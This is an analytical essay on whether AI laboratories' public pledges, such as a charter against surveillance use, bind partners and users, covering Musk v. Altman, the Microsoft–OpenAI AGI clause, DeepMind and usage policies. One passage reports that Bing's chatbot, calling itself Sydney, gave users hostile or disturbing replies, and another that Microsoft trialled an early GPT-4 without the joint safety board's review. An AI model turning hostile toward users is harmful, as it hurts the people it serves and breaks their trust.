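Property law can bind a later owner to a promise someone else made. In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised, for himself and later owners, to keep it free of buildings. The garden eventually passed to a man named Moxhay, who wanted to build on it and knew of the promise but had not made it. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the Lord Chancellor stopped him. He reasoned that otherwise the first buyer could have paid a low price for restricted land and resold it the next day at the full price.

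Like the garden's first buyer, the laboratory promised not to use something in a certain way and then passed it to someone who knew of the promise. If courts treated research results like the garden, knowing of the pledge might be enough to bind the vendor.

Later English judges narrowed the rule. The restriction must forbid something, not require it, the original parties must have meant it to bind later owners, and the person enforcing it must own nearby land that benefits. The new owner must have had notice, which for most land now depends on a public register. American courts apply broadly similar tests. The laboratory's pledge is a prohibition and the vendor knows about it, but the people the vendor tracks own no nearby land that the pledge protects. Nobody bargained for the charter, as Tulk had for his promise.

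Manufacturers have tried to attach restrictions to goods in the same way, mostly without success. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), a tobacco company printed minimum prices on its packets, with a notice that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to the conditions. An English judge held that a shop that bought from a wholesaler could ignore the notice even after reading it. In *Dr. Miles* (1911), the US Supreme Court refused to help a medicine maker control resale prices. The Court has since relaxed the competition rule from that case, but it has not adopted a general principle that restrictions on goods bind later buyers.

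Courts have made exceptions. In 1926 the Privy Council, a British court that heard appeals from the empire, stopped the new owner of a steamship from ignoring a hire contract it had known about when it bought the ship. New Hampshire's highest court reached a similar result in 1955 in a case about a restaurant whose seller had agreed to keep a supplier's jukebox there. But an English judge refused to follow the steamship decision in 1958, and in both cases the purchase would have defeated a particular business contract. The general objection to such restrictions is that buyers of tobacco or software cannot easily discover every promise a previous owner made, whereas buyers of land can search a register.

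Even a court that accepted restrictions on goods would have difficulty applying them to a published method, because the vendor that reads a paper and writes its own code has not acquired any object from the laboratory.

### Inducing a breach of contract

A stranger to a contract can be liable for persuading someone to break it. In the classic case, *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an opera singer had agreed to perform only at Lumley's theatre. Gye, a rival manager, then offered her more money. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, but a jury later found for Gye because it accepted that he had honestly believed she was free to leave.

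The judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI set out California's version of the rule in an order of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The claimant must prove that it had a valid contract with a third party, that the defendant knew about the contract and intentionally acted to induce its breach or disruption, that the contract was actually breached or disrupted, and that the claimant suffered damage as a result.

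If the vendor persuades the laboratory to abandon its pledge, a claim against the vendor fails because the pledge is not a contract, even if the vendor knew about the charter. An investor whose agreement puts the charter first does have a contract, but would have to show that the vendor knew about that agreement, not only the published charter. An investor who had shared in the profits would also have little to claim, as in a suit against the laboratory itself.

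The rule against inducing a breach of contract is much more useful where the laboratory has put its pledge into a contract with a reseller. Suppose the reseller has agreed not to supply surveillance firms, and a surveillance vendor that has seen this clause offers to pay the reseller double. The laboratory could then sue the vendor, even though the two never dealt with each other. The claim would be weaker if the vendor accepted what the reseller was already offering, since American courts generally look for something more than a willingness to do business. If the vendor copied the method from a paper, it would not have induced anyone to break a contract.

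### Helping someone break a trust

A trustee, who holds property for a purpose or for other people, is one kind of fiduciary. Someone who helps a trustee or other fiduciary breach their duty can also be liable. Under the California test in the January 2026 order, the helper must actually know of the specific breach of duty and give "substantial assistance or encouragement". A vague suspicion isn't enough, but a court can infer knowledge from circumstances showing that the helper must have known. English courts instead ask whether the helper acted dishonestly by ordinary standards, so someone who never learned the exact terms of the trust can still be liable.

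This is the most promising way to turn knowledge of a charter into liability. Suppose the laboratory is a charity and accepts a donation restricted to medical imaging research that must not serve surveillance. It then sells the resulting model to the vendor, whose purchasing manager has read the gift agreement and routes the payment through a shell company. The donor would have a serious claim against both the laboratory and the vendor.

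The claim would be much harder to win if it rested on the charter instead of the gift agreement. The vendor would know what the laboratory had said, but the donor would still have to prove that the words created a legal duty, that this sale broke it, and that the vendor knew both. "Avoid enabling" is vague enough that a buyer could sincerely believe a particular sale complied. And if the vendor built its system from a paper that the laboratory had published properly, the laboratory would have broken no duty, so the vendor could not have helped it break one.

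In the land, contract and trust cases, a stranger who knows about someone's existing obligation can become answerable for it, but that knowledge doesn't create the obligation. A developer that wants its charter to matter to partners therefore needs an enforceable duty behind it. A donation can create such a duty, and Musk tried to prove that his donations to OpenAI had done so.

### Musk v. Altman before trial

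Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court on 5 August 2024, and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. His main claim was that his gifts formed a charitable trust, on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. He alleged that OpenAI broke the trust by building a closed, profit-making business, and that Microsoft knowingly helped by investing in it and licensing its technology. The claim did not rest on the Charter, which OpenAI published after Musk had left its board.

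Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first considered whether the trust existed when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (4 March 2025). Musk had no contract or gift document that set out terms, only emails. In June 2015 he answered Altman's plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world" with "Agree on all". In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

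Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chances of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But she found that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause significant and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

OpenAI and Microsoft later asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing to decide. Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing on 7 January 2026 and ruled eight days later. OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust and that, in any case, Musk had given through funds that legally owned the money before passing it on. She rejected both arguments, relying partly on a case in which a California court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, after it failed to appoint anyone qualified to a chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed.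 She read California law as allowing a donor to enforce the terms of a gift alongside the attorney general.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had simply supported its general work. A gift to a charity creates a trust only when it is made for a specific purpose. Gonzalez Rogers held that a purpose can be specific even if the charity already pursues it, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. The parties disputed whether Musk had in fact attached his two conditions, so the claim went to trial.

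Two of the three claims against Microsoft failed at this stage. The claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract depended on an implied contract between Musk and OpenAI. Musk had dropped his own claim on that contract to pursue one for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. His separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft failed because he had no contract-like relationship with the company and had given it nothing directly. The judge said he could still seek the same remedy if he proved that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

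The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach survived, on evidence largely from the company's own files. In March 2018, after Altman described a new commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to notes from an October 2020 meeting, chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". Microsoft executives also knew that OpenAI had a nonprofit mission, that Musk was a major donor, and that a later restructuring plan aimed in part to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

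Microsoft also had evidence in its favour. OpenAI had declared in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals would not breach any obligation to others. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with Musk, and no witness had testified to telling Microsoft about any duties to him. Gonzalez Rogers held that this evidence contradicted Musk's case but did not defeat it. At this stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to him, so her ruling means only that a reasonable jury could have found that Microsoft knew.

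That ruling is still the closest a court in this case came to giving a developer's public mission some legal effect on its partner. The court treated Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI's mission as evidence about what else it must have known. A developer could send its charter to every prospective partner so that none could later claim ignorance, but a partner could respond, as Microsoft did, that the developer had assured it the deal broke no promises. The court did not decide whether an investment or a licence counts as substantial assistance, because Microsoft contested only its knowledge.

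### The trial and the verdict

By the time the trial opened on 27 April 2026, the case against OpenAI had narrowed to charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nine jurors would give an advisory verdict, which the judge could accept or reject. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days.

Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers first asked the jury whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years from when he knew or should have known that he had a trust claim, and two years for unjust enrichment. The trust claim was too late if he could have brought it before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he could have brought it before 5 August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, the cutoff was 14 November 2021.

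Musk testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't troubled him and that he recognized the breach only with the $10 billion deal of January 2023. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Microsoft argued that it knew of no conditions on Musk's donations and became involved only after he had left, as its lawyer Russell Cohen later told The American Lawyer (2026).

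On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had been filed too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and formally adopted it two days later. The Daily Journal noted that she had twice declined to end the case on the same ground because when Musk should have known of his claims was a question of fact.

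The press disagreed about why Microsoft won. The Daily Journal reported that Musk had missed the deadline for the claim against Microsoft too. Local News Matters reported that the claim failed because the trust claim had failed, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury never reached it. The verdict form supports Law360's account. Jurors answered only two of the form's eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and both concerned the claims against OpenAI.

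The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the deadline for suing makes a developer's promise harder to enforce. A developer can move away from its promises in small steps over several years. Someone who sues at the first step may be unable to prove a breach, but if they wait for clear proof, the deadline may pass while they are still only suspicious.

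### The appeal and what remains undecided

The case is not over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the court had set aside Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a later phase, so Musk could not ordinarily appeal until those were finished. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter final judgment on the first phase alone, which would allow an immediate appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to help settle the whole dispute. When Mondaq's article was published, some time after 10 August, she had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal.

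An appeal might not reach the questions about trusts, because Musk would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested he would face an uphill battle. The jury's role may also complicate the appeal. A law professor told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal judges would be reviewing Gonzalez Rogers's decision.

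No court has decided whether emails between founders can turn donations into a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI breached such a trust. Courts also have not decided how much a commercial partner must know about a charity's promises before investing in the charity becomes wrongful. The January ruling that donors can sue is a district court's reading of California law, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

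Even a complete victory for Musk would have done little to restrict downstream use. Microsoft would have been liable for helping OpenAI misuse charitable assets, regardless of how Microsoft's own products affected people. The precedent would not have made a partner liable for selling surveillance software if OpenAI had kept its commitments to its donors. The claim also depended on a charity and a donor, so it would not work against a laboratory funded entirely by investors.

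### What a knowing user might owe

Suppose the vendor's engineers read the laboratory's pledge against mass surveillance and then build their system from one of the laboratory's published papers. They have not breached a contract or a trust, or infringed a property right, but they may still have wronged the laboratory.

One argument that downstream users have a duty to respect a pledge they never made comes from the principle of fair play, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955. He argued that when people limit their own freedom for the sake of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint owe them similar restraint in return. A laboratory that pledges not to work on surveillance gives up revenue but still publishes its research, and other users may make sacrifices to respect the pledge. A vendor that uses the research for surveillance benefits from their restraint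 without showing any itself. If enough users ignore such pledges, laboratories will publish less, so the vendor helps to end the openness it benefits from.

Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot create obligations by handing out benefits nobody requested. He imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers, and denied that someone who had enjoyed listening would owe them a day's work. The objection is weaker in the vendor's case, because the vendor sought out the paper and could have used another method. A. John Simmons later relied on a similar distinction between benefits people willingly accept and those they merely receive.

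The opposing argument is that knowing what someone wants is different from agreeing to it. If an author could bind every reader by stating a wish in the preface, authors would have a power that no contract gives them, and an engineer who used 100 papers might have 100 conflicting duties. The laboratory could have kept its method secret or asked users to sign an agreement. By publishing without conditions, it arguably accepted that strangers would decide how to use the work.

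A pledge against something harmless is a better test of this disagreement than one against mass surveillance, because if mass surveillance is wrong, the vendor should avoid it whether or not anyone made a pledge. Suppose a laboratory whose founder dislikes advertising pledges that its work won't serve advertisers, and a small agency uses one of its papers to place advertisements for a bakery. Few people would think the agency had wronged anyone. But if the agency had asked the researchers for unpublished details, heard about the pledge from them and kept quiet about its plans, the researchers would have a fair complaint, because the agency would have let them help under a false impression.

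The agency knew of the pledge in both versions, so the difference seems to be how it obtained the work. If so, a vendor that only read the paper probably owes the laboratory very little, whatever it owes the people it tracks.

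## When a partner or parent company controls the product

Unlike a reader of a published paper, a business partner has a contract with the laboratory, so privity is no obstacle. The laboratory can write as much of its pledge into the contract as the partner will accept. In route (a) of the example, the partner licenses the laboratory's model, runs it on its own computers and sells it to the surveillance vendor. The laboratory has no agreement with the vendor, so it can stop the sale only by using rights it kept against the partner. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are the best-documented case, largely because Musk's lawsuit made many of the two companies' internal papers public.

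### What Microsoft received from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, according to court records that GeekWire reviewed, Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became the company's exclusive cloud provider. It also gained an effective veto over mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 includes these among the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval. Investors' votes were weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

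Microsoft's veto over mergers conflicted with the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, had made preserving that promise his top safety demand during the negotiations. According to the New Yorker's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to the demand, but as the deal was closing Amodei found that Microsoft could block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

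The 2019 memo supports Amodei's claim that the veto existed. His estimate of the damage is more debatable, since OpenAI had promised to assist a safer project, not to merge with it. OpenAI could presumably have shared safety research with a rival without asking Microsoft. But handing over the whole company would have required consent from Microsoft, an investor that had a great deal to lose.

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that year. Other customers could still send text to the model through OpenAI's hosted service, but only Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products. Three months earlier, OpenAI had justified offering its models only as a hosted service by saying that this let it respond to misuse and adjust access. That argument assumes that one company controls access, but after the licence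 Microsoft could also decide who used GPT-3 and for what.

Microsoft's leverage grew with its investment. In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating an investment of up to $2 billion more, Altman told Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". The following year, according to notes by executive Mira Murati, the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before making their next investment, which came to $10 billion in January 2023.

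GeekWire reports that Satya Nadella, testifying in the Musk trial, described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because it was outsourcing much of its core development and could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. He therefore wanted to guarantee Microsoft's access to whatever the partnership produced. That was reasonable for an investor to want, and it explains why a developer in OpenAI's position finds it hard to keep the power to say no.

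### The AGI clause

OpenAI did keep one such power. In 2019 it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but the licence would not cover any AGI that OpenAI built. Lawyers would call this a limit on the grant. Microsoft would have no permission to use AGI, so it did not have to promise how it would behave after AGI arrived. A developer can enforce such a limit more easily than a promise of good conduct, since it need only show that the partner used something outside the licence.

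The clause made part of the Charter a contract term. OpenAI had promised to use its influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and it would have more influence if its largest investor had no right to deploy AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial, copied the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, judging by the passage quoted in TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

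That definition works well enough in a statement of principles, but it is a poor trigger for ending a commercial right. Experts could reasonably disagree about what counts as "most" economically valuable work, or whether a system that needs occasional supervision is "highly autonomous". The companies apparently tried to fix this in 2023 by tying AGI to profits. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report by The Information that, under that year's agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

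A profit test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it has little to do with the Charter's purpose. A system could be dangerous years before it was capable of earning $100 billion. Under the reported test, Microsoft would lose its access only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed. The clause would therefore offer no protection in the years when commercial pressure was strongest, and would take effect only once Microsoft had no further financial claim.

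Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it might do so prematurely. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft and would have gained commercially from ending the arrangement. A developer that can cancel its partner's rights by judging its own technology has a motive to make that judgement for the wrong reasons.

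OpenAI also had a motive never to declare AGI, because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and a declaration would probably have started a lawsuit that put both at risk. After the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft set up a new subsidiary and offered to hire him and his colleagues, at a cost it put at roughly $25 billion. GeekWire's documents also show Nadella objecting to particular candidates for the new board. Nadella testified that OpenAI's side had asked for his views and could have ignored them, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Even so, directors who could not replace their chief executive without risking the loss of most of the staff would have found it very hard to take AGI away from Microsoft.

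The AGI clause would not have restricted the surveillance vendor in any case. It withheld AGI from Microsoft but did not limit who Microsoft could sell less advanced systems to, and tracking people across cameras and summarising their messages doesn't require AGI. The clause was therefore narrower than the Charter's promise to avoid enabling harmful uses, which covers "AI or AGI".

### How OpenAI traded the clause away

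The companies dismantled the clause in two steps. The first coincided with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which Microsoft could block under a veto it had obtained in 2019. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but confirmed that its approval rights covered the restructuring. A large investment in OpenAI led by SoftBank also depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

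Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not say what those guardrails were or who would judge whether they were appropriate. Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though even without it the research rights would have expired after 2030.

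By the end of October 2025, the clause no longer did what OpenAI had designed it to do. If OpenAI had built AGI the following month, Microsoft could still have sold it. Press reports said the April 2026 revision removed a threat to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, but that threat had mostly ended about six months earlier.

The October agreement also loosened a restriction on Microsoft's own research. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said those limits were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The computing limit is the only disclosed term that restricted what Microsoft could build with OpenAI's results.

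In a joint statement of February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms that mention neither. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The phrase applies only to the payments, but Willison is almost certainly right. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer feared OpenAI would trigger the clause (published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*).

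OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plans to sell on Amazon's platform. In effect, OpenAI gave up what remained of a safeguard inspired by its Charter in return for commercial freedom.

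It's less clear that humanity lost much by the exchange. By April the clause mainly decided who would earn money from AGI, and a non-exclusive licence at least lets OpenAI supply other distributors. The real loss came earlier, when OpenAI accepted that its partner could keep using models built after AGI. OpenAI needed that partner's signature at the time, which probably influenced its decision.

The April revision left OpenAI with one limit. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a "wind-down process" to stop transferring its frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs for commercial use. This may matter for safety as well as competition, because Microsoft's research rights under the October terms extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The nonprofit's safety committee could therefore have halted a public release without ending Microsoft's rights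 to the model. If the wind-down covers such models, it closes that gap. But the companies' joint announcement does not mention the wind-down, and OpenAI has not explained who decides what Microsoft needs.

Press accounts disagree about whether Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models continues after 2032. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft will then retain a non-exclusive licence, while Exame (2026) reports that the licence is valid until 2032. The announcement, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published in identical words, supports Exame. Microsoft has a licence to models and products "through 2032", and that licence "will now be non-exclusive", so the exclusivity ended in April 2026. The unpublished contract might let Microsoft keep running models it already has, but neither company has announced any right that continues after 2032.

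| Agreement | What Microsoft could do | What OpenAI could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Commercialise pre-AGI technology; veto mergers and changes of structure | AGI, once OpenAI's board declared it |
| September 2020 | Build GPT-3 into its products, as the only licensee | The same |
| January 2023 | Continue to commercialise pre-AGI technology | AGI, reportedly now defined by potential profits |
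| October 2025 | Use models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI; use research methods for a shorter period | Consumer hardware; research methods after verified AGI or 2030 |
| April 2026 | Use models and products through 2032, without exclusivity | Frontier research that Microsoft does not need to commercialise |

### Bing and the test in India

A licence determines what a partner may release, but the developer may still disagree about when a product is ready. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to settle such questions. In a document for the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment downstream. They established the process in 2021, before any law required one, and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

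In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on a version of GPT-4, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon gave some users hostile or disturbing replies, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations in response. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move more slowly. According to a summary by HKCERT, OpenAI's main concern was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers if Microsoft integrated the technology without more training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives the same account.

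Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had not launched on the first day he saw the model, "because we had to do a lot of work to build a safety harness". He also suggested that some problems appear only when the public uses a system. This point has some merit, although OpenAI had reportedly predicted the kind of failure that occurred. The harm was also modest, and Microsoft corrected much of it within days.

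The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's rights than about Microsoft's recklessness. According to the Journal, OpenAI gave advice and Microsoft declined it. There is no sign that OpenAI used any right it may have had to stop the launch. It may even have formally approved the launch, since Microsoft says the two companies reviewed GPT-4 together. Neither company has explained what happens when their representatives on the safety board disagree.

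The Indian case is more serious because Microsoft apparently skipped the review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In the New Yorker's version, which thezvi quotes, the director Tasha McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the safety review "just was kind of completely ignored".

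The accounts differ on what Microsoft released. Hagey names GPT-4, but the New Yorker describes an early version of ChatGPT. In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true of the 2020 tests, but it doesn't establish what Microsoft used two years later. When the New York Times reported the allegation in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After publication, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

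That admission settles the central fact, but not how many people used the model or whether it harmed anyone. Microsoft's position is somewhat persuasive if "small trials" is accurate, because a review designed for product launches might reasonably exempt limited experiments. But the employee who approached McCauley is unlikely to have called the release a breach if the companies had intended such an exemption.

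Microsoft could run the trials because it already had the model. According to the Lokmat Times, The Wall Street Journal reported that a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. When a partner holds the weights, a requirement to get the developer's approval depends on the partner remembering to follow it. OpenAI's directors heard about this violation by chance, and no penalty for it has become public.

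### When the partner chooses the customer

The closest parallel to the surveillance vendor is the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since neither earlier episode concerned a harmful customer. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military was using OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military. That reply accurately described route (a), and it shows why a developer's promise about its own customers can fail to cover people who use its work.

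In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company said it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

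It's unclear whether OpenAI's models played any part in the surveillance that the Guardian described, which involved calls stored on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft based its decision on its own terms of service and review, with no visible influence from OpenAI's Charter. If Microsoft had found nothing wrong with the contract, OpenAI would have needed a right to intervene, and none of the companies' published terms gives it one.

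### DeepMind and Google

A laboratory that sells itself gives up more than one that licenses its technology, because the buyer then controls the laboratory. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had negotiated conditions for the sale. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, later said Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and news reports at the time described a planned ethics board.

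The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that, before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give the ethics board control of DeepMind's AGI, if it ever built one. As with OpenAI's AGI clause, a laboratory accepted a much larger company's money for its ordinary technology but tried to keep its most powerful technology out of that company's sole control. Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have worked.

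DeepMind's leaders evidently doubted that these protections were enough, because they spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their proposals included a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined unit developed the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses and governments.

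The merger created a difficulty that the parties may not have anticipated when they agreed to the 2014 conditions. A promise about "DeepMind's technology" is fairly clear while DeepMind is a separate laboratory, but it is much harder to apply to a model that hundreds of people from both groups built together. Google could plausibly say that Gemini is Google's technology rather than DeepMind's.

It is also unclear who would enforce the promise. DeepMind is a subsidiary, and a parent company can ordinarily replace its subsidiary's directors, so DeepMind is very unlikely to sue Google. DeepMind's founders might have a claim if they signed the conditions in their own names as sellers, but they would be suing their employer. Although OpenAI depends on Microsoft, it could at least threaten to use its rights and get something in return for giving them up.

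Time reported in August 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, which they saw as inconsistent with Google's published principles. Google answered that its work complied with those principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

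Six months later, on 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications that its AI principles had ruled out, which included weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It had adopted the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained in a joint post that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google now promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

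Google can still cite the new wording to refuse some military and surveillance work, but customers and employees can no longer point to a category of work that Google has ruled out. Google needed nobody's permission for the change. Whatever remained of the 2014 condition gave no visible protection, and one of the two men who announced the change had negotiated that condition.

### Which rights preserve influence

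Microsoft's own veto was the most effective right in this history. Because OpenAI needed its signature, Microsoft could demand concessions without proving that OpenAI had broken a promise or persuading a court that a term was clear. A laboratory could seek similar power over its partner, for instance by requiring the partner to get the laboratory's written consent before supplying any police force or intelligence agency. In the example, the partner could not then lawfully sell to the surveillance vendor until the laboratory agreed. The partner would have to reveal its customers and accept delays, so a laboratory that badly needs money is unlikely to get such a term.

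A right to approve products before release is easier to negotiate, since both companies want to avoid embarrassment. This right would probably not stop the vendor, because a reviewer who tests a general-purpose model for dangerous behaviour may never learn who will buy it. The Indian tests also suggest that a laboratory should not hand over a model until the review is complete, since Microsoft couldn't have overlooked the safety board if it had still been waiting for the weights.

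A reversion clause returns rights to the developer when a specified event occurs. If the clause can only end the whole partnership, the laboratory will tolerate a great deal before using it. A narrower clause would be more credible. For example, a partner that sold to a surveillance firm might lose its licence for government customers for a year. The event should also be something an outsider can verify, such as a signed contract or a missed audit. Even then, a partner that has the model weights could keep using them after losing the right to, and the laboratory would have to go to court.

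Limits on transfer avoid that problem because the developer can enforce them by withholding its research. OpenAI's wind-down of research transfers should make it harder for Microsoft to build its own successors to OpenAI's models. The wind-down doesn't affect the models Microsoft already has, and the surveillance vendor wants a working product rather than the research behind it.

A laboratory in route (a) would therefore do best to combine a ban on surveillance customers with a right to suspend deliveries. The partner's strongest reason to respect the ban would be that it wants the next model. Under the published terms, OpenAI has weakened that incentive by licensing its models and products to Microsoft through 2032. Unless the unpublished contract contains an exception, OpenAI could not lawfully hold back a new commercial model merely because it disapproved of one of Microsoft's customers.

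## Usage policies for hosted models, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In route (b), the surveillance vendor must accept the laboratory's terms before opening an account, and the laboratory can later cut off its access. Few developers have this much control on any other route, but the value of that control depends on what the developer can see and how badly it wants the customer.

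### From a principle to a contract

A pledge that "our work will not serve mass surveillance" is too vague for a contract, so the developer's staff first have to turn it into a list of forbidden uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids its commercial customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and gives facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned facial recognition databases built without people's consent and required customers to get the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. The vendor's system would break Anthropic's rule and probably OpenAI's.

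A list of prohibited uses is easier to apply than a principle, but it permits any use its drafters left out. For example, a vendor that only summarised public posts for a city police force might comply with both lists, though the people who wrote the posts could reasonably call the work surveillance.

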